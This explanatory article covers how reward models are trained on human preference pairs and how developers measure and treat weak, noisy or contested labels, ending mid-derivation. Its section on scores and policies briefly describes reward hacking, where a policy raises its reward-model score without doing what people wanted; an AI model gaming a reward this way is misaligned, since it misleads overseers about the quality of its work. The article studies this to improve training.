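# How to treat weak and ambiguous preference pairs when training a reward model

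## How human comparisons train a reward model, and what makes a pair weak

A reward model gives a single score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give that response the higher score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main ways developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant.

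Each comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the person preferred. A pair is weak if the person was nearly guessing or if another person might have chosen the other response. The label doesn't show this, so standard training treats weak pairs exactly like clear ones.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. They then trained the fine-tuned model to produce responses that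 the reward model scored higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler interface used at Anthropic, in which a crowdworker chatted with a model and picked one of two possible replies at each turn to continue with.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the reward gap, meaning A's score minus B's:

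P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only gaps matter, because adding 10 to the score of every response changes none of the probabilities.

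The reward model learns by minimising the log loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the model already scored the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scored the rejected one higher. Differentiating the loss shows that each label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by the same amount, 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

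| Reward gap, A minus B | P(A preferred) | Loss if the label is A | Push if the label is A | Loss if the label is B | Push if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, and each update moves a score by a tenth of the push. A label for A takes the scores to 1.24 and 0.76. A label for B takes them to 1.14 and 0.86, a larger move, because the label was the less expected one. (In a real network the update changes shared parameters, so the scores of other responses shift as well.)

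When 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a single label goes against the majority 40% of the time, even if no one makes a mistake. This does no harm if many people label the pair. At a gap of about 0.4, which is the correct gap for a 60/40 split, six labels in ten push the gap up with a force of 0.4 and four in ten push it down with a force of 0.6, so the two cancel. With only one label, the pair has no opposing label to limit the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in that label's direction. The correction has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, and a large model can fit individual labels before those pairs have had much effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model overfit after a single pass when they shuffled all their comparisons together, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

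### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model that learns to produce high-scoring responses. Its training objective is the reward minus a penalty, averaged over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy writes:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the penalty for that response is 2.3β. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two purposes for the penalty. It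 preserves variety, so that the policy does not collapse onto one high-scoring answer, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

The weight β also determines how much a small reward gap matters. The policy that maximises this objective exactly multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either response in the 60/40 pair. With β at 1, the optimal policy chooses A over B 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, it is 55 times as likely to write A as B, so it chooses A 98% of the time. Training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a slight majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour. If the reward model learned the gap from a single label that went against the majority, that behaviour will favour the response the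 minority preferred.

Two properties of a reward model therefore matter once a policy trains on it. One is calibration, or how closely the probabilities implied by the reward gaps match how often people choose each response. Among pairs with a gap of 0.4, people should pick the higher-scoring response about 60% of the time. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy at each gap with the sigmoid curve. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

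The other is resistance to reward hacking. A policy hacks the reward when it gets higher scores from the reward model without doing more of what people wanted. To look for this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) links reward hacking to noisy labels, because reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns in them and the policy then exploits the resulting blind spots.

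### Three meanings of "weak"

Researchers call a pair weak on three different grounds, and they do not always say which.

Stated strength is the annotator's own rating of how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Annotators chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. People use such scales differently. One vendor's annotators mostly answered "better", while a second vendor's, who handled the multilingual pairs, leaned towards "slightly better", though easier prompts may account for some of that difference.

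Vote share is the fraction of annotators who preferred a given response, and a pair is weak in this sense when the vote splits. Measuring it takes several annotators per pair, which is expensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has more than 233,000 comparisons from five countries. For about 2,500 of its sets of responses, at least ten people annotated each set. Many other datasets have only one label per pair, so vote share can't be measured.

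The reward gap depends on both the pair and the reward model. Anyone with a trained model can compute it for every pair without asking another human. Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged the gap over ten reward models. In one pair, the user wanted help with a running routine, and both responses only asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind. The mean gap was 0.0027. In another, the user asked for a singer's home address, and one response refused while the other supplied an address. The mean gap was 9.16.

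A pair can be weak in only one of these senses. For example, two answers might be identical except for a typo in one, and all ten annotators might choose the clean version but rate it only "slightly better". The stated strength is low, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the unanimous votes will learn a large gap, because the gap reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much it matters. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same point algebraically in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the difference in quality and the noise in people's judgments both double, every choice probability stays the same, so only the ratio of the difference to the noise can be estimated from binary choices.

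A pair can also be weak only in its vote. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a loss, where one group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith and another wants a secular one. Annotators drawn equally from both groups might split five to five, each ticking "much better", while a reward model trained mostly on labels from secular annotators gives the two replies very different scores. Or a pair may be weak only in the reward model's scores, as when two answers about a drug dose differ by one digit and every pharmacist emphatically picks the same one, but a small model scores them alike.

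Real data also show that annotators can state only a weak preference and still mostly agree on which response is better. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's vote at a time in HelpSteer3 and, where the remaining annotators all favored the same response, counted how often the held-out vote matched theirs. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference was slight (1.5 or less on a scale that runs to 3), and every time when their average preference was stronger.

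Both figures are higher than the raw votes would give, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered the votes. They collected three to five per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If two votes averaged more than 1.5 points in favor of one response, a third vote for the other response would have broken that limit, so the perfect score follows from the filter. The same caution applies to the dataset's reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figures still support the narrower finding that nearly everyone can share a judgment of "slightly better".

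### How often people agree

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and that labellers in a separate group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The same year, Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on some 320 comparisons, which they suspected were harder than average. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

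The 72.6% agreement rate in InstructGPT could arise without any labels being wrong. If a share p of people prefers A, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A dataset in which every pair split 84 to 16 would therefore produce this rate, with about one label in six going against the majority. A dataset in which 45% of pairs were unanimous and the rest were even splits would also produce it. These two datasets need very different handling, but the average agreement rate is not enough to distinguish them.

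How often people agree also depends heavily on which responses they compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a human writer, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same trained policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that pairs of similar outputs have no clear right answer, and that such pairs play a large part in training because they come from a single policy. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy fell when both responses scored highly. This suggests that better policies will produce more weak pairs, although part of the drop may be because the researchers had fewer high-quality responses to train on.

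Newer figures fall in much the same range, even when the annotators are experts who take their time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fresh human annotation matched the original human-verified labels 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the measure. At the low end, annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time.

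People also sometimes change their answer when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, with one response in each pair written with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had answered "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The overall rate still shows that some of the disagreement in preference data comes from individuals answering inconsistently. Some may also come from carelessness, from opposed values, or, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues,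 from annotators who had no preference until they were asked for one.

### Four treatments

A developer can discard weak pairs and train only on the choices that look clear. Bai and colleagues did this when they dropped the lowest grade of stated strength. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made a much stricter cut, keeping only the 291 "much better" judgments out of 673 that named a winner. A second treatment weights pairs by strength, so that an emphatic choice influences the scores more than a hesitant one, or has to produce a wider reward gap. A third models the noise by assuming that some fraction of the labels, the flip rate, records the reverse of the true preference, and changes the loss so that no single label counts as certain. A fourth keeps weak pairs as a record of disagreement and trains the reward model to predict a tie, a vote share or a spread of scores instead of the single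 winner that the standard method predicts.

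## Measuring how weak each pair is

A developer has to identify weak pairs before treating them differently, and the ways of doing so vary greatly in cost. Some rely on people, either by asking annotators how strong their preference is or by collecting several annotations of the same pair. Others rely on an ensemble of reward models trained on the same data, a committee of reward models trained on other data, or a general language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge).

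| Measure | What it records | Typical cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stated strength | One annotator's rating of how much better the chosen response is | One extra click |
| Repeated annotation | Vote share | 28 to 97 human labels, for a margin of 10 points |
| Ensemble trained on the same data | Average and spread of the reward gap | 20 scores, after ten training runs |
| Committee of outside reward models | How many models agree with the label | 16 scores from eight models, no training |
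| LLM judge | One model's choice, or its probability for each choice | One to a dozen model calls |

### Measures that rely on people

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer the chosen response adds almost no work if the developer does it while collecting labels, but adding these ratings later means going back to the annotators. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets and noted that few such datasets include human scores for how much better the chosen response is.

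The rating also has two weaknesses. The first is that annotators set different bars for "much better", as the two vendors' annotators in HelpSteer3 may have done. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing each rating with the same annotator's other ratings, if the dataset records who labelled what. The second, which is harder to fix, is that an annotator may tick "slightly better" either because the responses hardly differ or because they differ a great deal and the annotator can't tell which is right.

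Repeated annotation measures the vote share directly, but it takes many labels. Estimating a vote share p to within a margin E requires about

n = z² · p(1 − p) / E²

labels, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.15 for 75%. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a range of 28 to 97 labels per pair for a margin of 10 percentage points when the vote share lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The formula reproduces both ends, but they come from different confidence levels. At 95% confidence, an evenly split pair needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96.04 labels, which rounds up to 97, and a 70/30 pair needs 81. The figure of 28 applies to a 70/30 pair at 75% confidence, where the estimate misses by more than 10 points about one time in four. For the 160,000 or so training pairs in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset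 that Anthropic released in 2022, this comes to between 4.5 million and 15.5 million labels.

Projects that collect several labels per pair often stop at three to five. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training then takes the majority choice, so it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Keeping the vote counts would help, but five votes give little information about any one pair. If people are evenly split, five of them will vote 4–1 about 31% of the time and unanimously about 6% of the time. If people are split 80/20, five will vote 3–2 about 26% of the time.

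To get more from a few votes, Huang and colleagues weight each one by the annotator's estimated reliability. Their method gives each annotator a table of the probabilities that they vote for A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie. The true preferences are unknown, so the method estimates them from the votes, uses those estimates to update the tables, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of voting correctly. The consistency of a pair is 1 − H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote. A 5–0 vote has a consistency of 1, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators has a consistency of 0.03. If the three majority voters each have a reliability of 0.9 and the other two each have 0.5, the 3–2 vote has a consistency of 0.16.

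Huang and colleagues leave tie votes out of the consistency score because a tie vote usually expresses indifference or uncertainty rather than opposition. This separates a near-tie from a contested pair. But if one annotator chooses A and four vote for a tie, the consistency is a perfect 1, unless the earlier step has already classed the pair as a tie and dropped it. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so an annotator who consistently holds a minority view will look unreliable.

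Developers can afford repeated annotation on a sample of pairs, which can show what kind of dataset they have. The two hypothetical datasets described earlier have the same 72.6% agreement rate, but annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair in the first, while in the second they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Collecting ten labels on each of 500 random pairs, or 5,000 labels in all, would distinguish the two datasets. About 17% of the sampled pairs would get ten identical votes in the first dataset, compared with 45% in the second. The other 159,500 pairs would still be unmeasured, which is why developers turn to models.

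### The reward gap from an ensemble

In early 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, all from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with the same pairs in different orders. For every pair, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward gaps (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's). The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher on those pairs, even though they had been trained to score it lower.

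To check what the gap meant, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by their mean gap, divided them into groups of 500, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of those in the lowest group. Judged against GPT-4's labels, the original labels near zero were hardly more informative than a coin flip. In the lowest group, GPT-4's labels usually matched the reward models' preferences rather than the human annotator's.

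The researchers then sorted the training pairs by mean gap, cut them into tenths, and trained a new reward model from scratch on each tenth. They tested all of these models on held-out pairs:

- The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than random guessing.
- The next two tenths, with gaps around zero, produced models that were right about half the time.
- The remaining six tenths produced models that did much better. The highest tenth was not the best of them, because its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model was learning surface patterns.

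When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, models trained on those pairs became accurate. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same team, also reports experiments on several human preference datasets in which the gap indicated data quality.

These results show that the low-gap labels contradict the main pattern in the data, but the labels aren't necessarily mistakes. Suppose a quarter of annotators sincerely prefer short, blunt answers and everyone else prefers long, polite ones. A model trained only on the minority's labels would also do worse than chance on held-out pairs labelled mostly by the others, and reversing the minority's labels would also improve its accuracy, even though they were sincere.

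Lin and colleagues tested a simpler version of the measure, the absolute reward gap from a single reward model trained on all the data. They drew 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by gap. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half the pairs and agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs, had splits ranging from 6–6 to 9–3 on nearly 40%, and agreed with the original labels less than 50% of the time.

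The trend is in the expected direction, but each fifth holds only about 100 pairs, so each share is uncertain by about 10 points. The figures imply that GPT-4 chose the same response at least 10 times out of 12 on more than 60% of the pairs with the smallest gaps. GPT-4 may have detected differences that the reward model missed, or its repeated answers may agree more often than different people do, so 12 answers from one model can't replace the votes of 12 people.

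### Circularity

In both experiments, the researchers used reward models to check the same labels the models had learned from. This can mislead in several ways.

A model that has memorised a wrong label will give the pair a positive gap, so the label will look correct. Developers can avoid this by scoring each pair with a model that never trained on it, for example by splitting the data into five parts, training on four and scoring the fifth. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 used held-out pairs, so memorisation doesn't affect it. Their 25% figure is the share of training pairs with negative gaps, and it might have been higher on pairs the models had not seen.

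Held-out scoring doesn't help with errors that many annotators share. If annotators often chose the longer response without checking its facts, every model trained on their labels will learn to prefer longer responses, and the bad labels will have large positive gaps. Labels from the few annotators who did check the facts will look wrong.

A negative gap can also mark a real difference between groups of people. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses pairs with negative gaps to train a reward model for a minority group. It scores the group's pairs with a reward model trained on global preferences and keeps those where that model disagrees with the group's label, about a third to a half of the data, on the assumption that they show what is distinctive about the group. Cleaning the same dataset by removing pairs with negative gaps would discard the pairs this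 method keeps.

Finally, a gap near zero may mean only that the model can't tell which answer is better, even though people would prefer one, as with the two drug-dose answers that differ by one digit. Mislabeled pairs also end up in the same part of the ranking as difficult ones. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for choosing which pairs to send to human annotators, reports that wrong labels in HH-RLHF and in a dataset of Reddit summaries were mixed in with the hard pairs the method was meant to find.

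When the mean gap is near zero, the ensemble's standard deviation can help show whether the models agree that the pair is close or haven't learned how to judge it. The standard deviation is high if some models strongly favour A and others strongly favour B, and low if all ten gaps are near zero. In the pair about a running routine, whose mean gap was almost zero, it was 0.22. With ten models, no single gap can then be more than 0.66 from the mean, so every model gave each response between a 34% and a 66% chance of being preferred. Another pair, about studying for a test, had a mean gap of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so all ten models must have ranked the rejected response higher.

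But this only partly solves the problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' ten models shared a base model and a dataset and differed only in the order of training. If none of them can detect the digit in the drug dose, all ten will give a gap near zero and the standard deviation will be small too. The standard deviation also tends to grow with the size of the gap. Across the whole dataset it was flat in the middle and higher at both ends, so a low standard deviation is normal when the gap is near zero and is weak evidence by itself.

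How long a model has trained also matters. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's version of the reward gap is computed from the policy's probabilities. In a small model, the correlation between this gap and a pair's estimated usefulness for training was as high as 0.67 early on but fell to 0.06 after five passes through the data. A reward model's gaps may also become less informative as it memorises its labels, which is a reason to measure them after a single pass.

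### Outside reward models

Scoring pairs with a committee of reward models trained on other data avoids the most direct form of circularity, in which a model judges the labels it was trained on. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored HH-RLHF with eight reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard, arguing that such models are less likely to have overfitted to the dataset's errors. All eight agreed with the human label on 37.07% of pairs, four to seven on 37.16%, one to three on 18.66%, and none on 7.11%. All eight agreed with the label on only 22.29% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 42.40% of helpfulness pairs.

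The researchers then had three annotators relabel 40 pairs from each of the four groups, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The more models had agreed with the original label, the more often the annotators did too. The annotators answered "both are bad" for many of the harmlessness pairs on which the models had disagreed. Disagreement among the models may therefore mean that both responses are unacceptable, which a reward model's comparison of two scores can't capture.

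The eight models' votes also aren't independent. Developers often train public reward models on overlapping datasets, and the models may all favor longer responses or a certain tone. A 4–4 split therefore doesn't mean that half of people would choose each response.

Using only one outside model takes less compute and gives similar totals. Djuhera and colleagues found that a single reward model agreed with the label on 70% to 80% of pairs in four of their five datasets. Some of those labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, so part of the disagreement is between two models.

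In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human annotators checked the decisions of two older reward models. When the models agreed with the original label, the annotators also agreed with it 69% to 72% of the time. When the models contradicted the label, the annotators agreed with the models only 57% to 61% of the time. Contradicted labels were therefore wrong somewhat more often than right, and many of these pairs may have been close calls. GPT-4 disagreed with the labels much more often in the lowest group of HH-RLHF, but that group was an extreme selection from a different dataset.

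Estimates of how many labels in a dataset are wrong vary just as widely. In HH-RLHF, about a quarter of the labels look doubtful, whether that means a negative mean gap in the ensemble or support from at most three of the eight models in the outside committee. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 38.97% for HH-RLHF, 3.58% for NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, and 47.77% for SHP, which is built from Reddit votes. If nearly 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be almost useless, so that figure probably includes some close or contested pairs.

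### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training either. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had GPT-4o score both responses to each prompt, in random order to limit position bias, and counted the label as wrong if the rejected response scored higher. They then read 100 pairs from HH-RLHF on which this judge disagreed with a committee of six outside reward models. The disagreements were usually over responses of similar quality. If both responses were harmful, the judge still had to favour one, so it had about an even chance of confirming the label. The committee tended to split on such pairs, which showed that they were weak.

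A judge can measure weakness better if it can express indifference. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used a language model to estimate, for each pair and each of 66 values, the probabilities that a judge would prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference. A pair with a high probability of "no preference" on every value is probably a near-tie, whereas a pair on which one value clearly favours A and another clearly favours B may be one that divides people. A single overall score could be near zero for both. These probabilities are still a model's guesses about what someone with a given value would choose, and people may not hold the values in the proportions the developer assumes.

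### Weak for people, useful for the model

A measure of weakness doesn't settle how useful a pair is for training. The vote share depends on the people who judge the pair, but its usefulness also depends on what the model already knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated usefulness with an influence score:

influence(pair) ≈ ∇L_validation · ∇ℓ_pair

The score is the dot product of two gradients, one for the loss on a validation set and one for the loss on the pair. A positive score means that a small training step on the pair would also reduce the validation loss. The researchers scored 5,000 pairs, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, then continued DPO training separately on the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring thirds.

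Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, as the models widened the gaps on a few pairs and narrowed them on many others. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. The researchers attribute this to noise in the validation labels, which means the pairs that match those labels most closely are not the most reliable. Similarly, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the tenth of pairs with the largest reward gaps was not the best one to train on.

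The pairs that this approach selected also varied from model to model, with more overlap within a family of models than between families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores doesn't account for these differences, and it sometimes gave worse results than using all the data. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the win rate on a set of 80 prompts from 62% to 52%, though it made almost no difference on a larger set of 805 prompts. All of this evidence comes from DPO, so it is a reason to be careful about reusing one model's selection for another, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for reward models. Exact influence scores are also slow to compute, taking about ten hours for the 5,000 pairs on one of the small models, compared with five minutes for an approximation that needs no gradients.

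### Testing a measure before relying on it

Yeh and Li point out that no one can compute how many bad labels a cleaning method misses, or how many good ones it flags, because preference data has no ground truth. A developer can still check a measure such as the reward gap against human judgments on a sample. The budget of 5,000 labels would cover 20 labels on each of 250 pairs, with 50 pairs drawn from each fifth of the data by reward gap. With 20 labels, an evenly split pair has about a 4% chance of a 15–5 or more lopsided result, while an 80/20 pair has about an 80% chance. If most of the pairs with small gaps get lopsided labels, the reward model fails to capture a difference that people can see, and its gap is a poor guide to which pairs are weak.

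## Finding out why a pair is weak: mistakes, near-ties, absent opinions and real disagreement

Suppose ten annotators judge the same pair and split five to five. They may all find the responses about equally good, which makes the pair a near-tie. They may have no opinion on the subject and choose a response only because the task requires it. Half may have missed a factual error that the other half caught. Or five may want a short answer and five a long one, which makes it a diverging pair.

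The right treatment depends on the cause. Correcting a mistaken label improves the data, but if people really disagree, changing one side's labels to match the other's erases somebody's view. Recording a near-tie as a tie does no harm because either response will do, whereas in a real disagreement each response disappoints half the people. If the annotators have no opinion, collecting more labels from them adds nothing. The cause can't be identified from one label, or even from ten labels by ten people, because all four causes can produce the same vote.

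Two recent papers differ on which causes matter most. One attributes most disagreement to people's tastes and ambiguous prompts, while the other argues that many annotators have no stable preference to report.

### Disagreements with a visible reason

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset that predates HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. They selected pairs on which annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite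 responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers call these cases "diverging preferences" but selected them by votes alone, so the cases can include mistakes and guesses. Random variation could also produce disagreement rates this high. If every pair in a dataset split 84 to 16, four annotators would disagree on about half of the pairs.

The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of the splits into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

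| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
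| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." The two responses read this request in different but reasonable ways. One described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a database command prompt and waited for input.

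The percentages add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 review of research on annotator disagreement, restates this finding to mean that fewer than 25% of cases are pure annotation error.

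The evidence doesn't fully support that restatement. The "errors" category covers errors in the responses, which some annotators miss and others consider unimportant. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who clicked the wrong button or guessed. Someone reading two responses can see that one is longer, but can't tell whether length is why the annotators disagreed. The researchers also coded only split pairs, so the table doesn't show whether differences in length are less common when annotators agree. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately on the full set of causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

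### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether annotators had a preference in the first place. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever features stand out, so it may change when the wording or context changes.
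- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues' first test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses. They looked for annotators who had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

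One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

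The sample is small, and the researchers classified the cases by their own judgment. They chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent ratings and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. All 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes, but the researchers used the type of content to decide the classification, so this pattern is weak support for the classification.

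A stable preference could also explain the greeting scores. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw the number. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they rated up to four responses to their opening message and two at each later turn. A participant might give the same greeting 10 beside three warmer ones and 100 beside three broken ones. A preference pair records only which response won, so an annotator's scores can change a lot without changing any label.

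The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that, in their judgment, made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

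Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these gaps as constructed preferences, but the averages suggest a mixture of constructed preferences and random inconsistency. For the reactor prompts, the mean rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording, which suggests that the wording shifted ratings in one direction. For two prompts about security research, 22.2% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the means were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). Random inconsistency could produce that result. Distinguishing it from constructed preferences would require ratings of identical prompts as a baseline, which PluriHarms doesn't have.

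### Comparing people with themselves

The two accounts conflict over a pair like the one about the necklace. If four annotators split two to two, Zhang and colleagues would infer that two of them like detail and two like brevity. Ghafouri and colleagues would ask whether each annotator might choose differently next week, depending on what caught their attention. Both teams inferred what annotators were thinking partly by reading the texts. If the same people judged the same pair again, the first account predicts that they would tend to repeat their choices, and the second that some might change them.

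Let W be how often a person gives the same answer twice, and B how often two different people give the same answer. If each annotator i chooses A with probability p_i, and the average of these probabilities is p̄, then on a single pair

W − B = 2 · Var(p_i) and 1 − B = 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)

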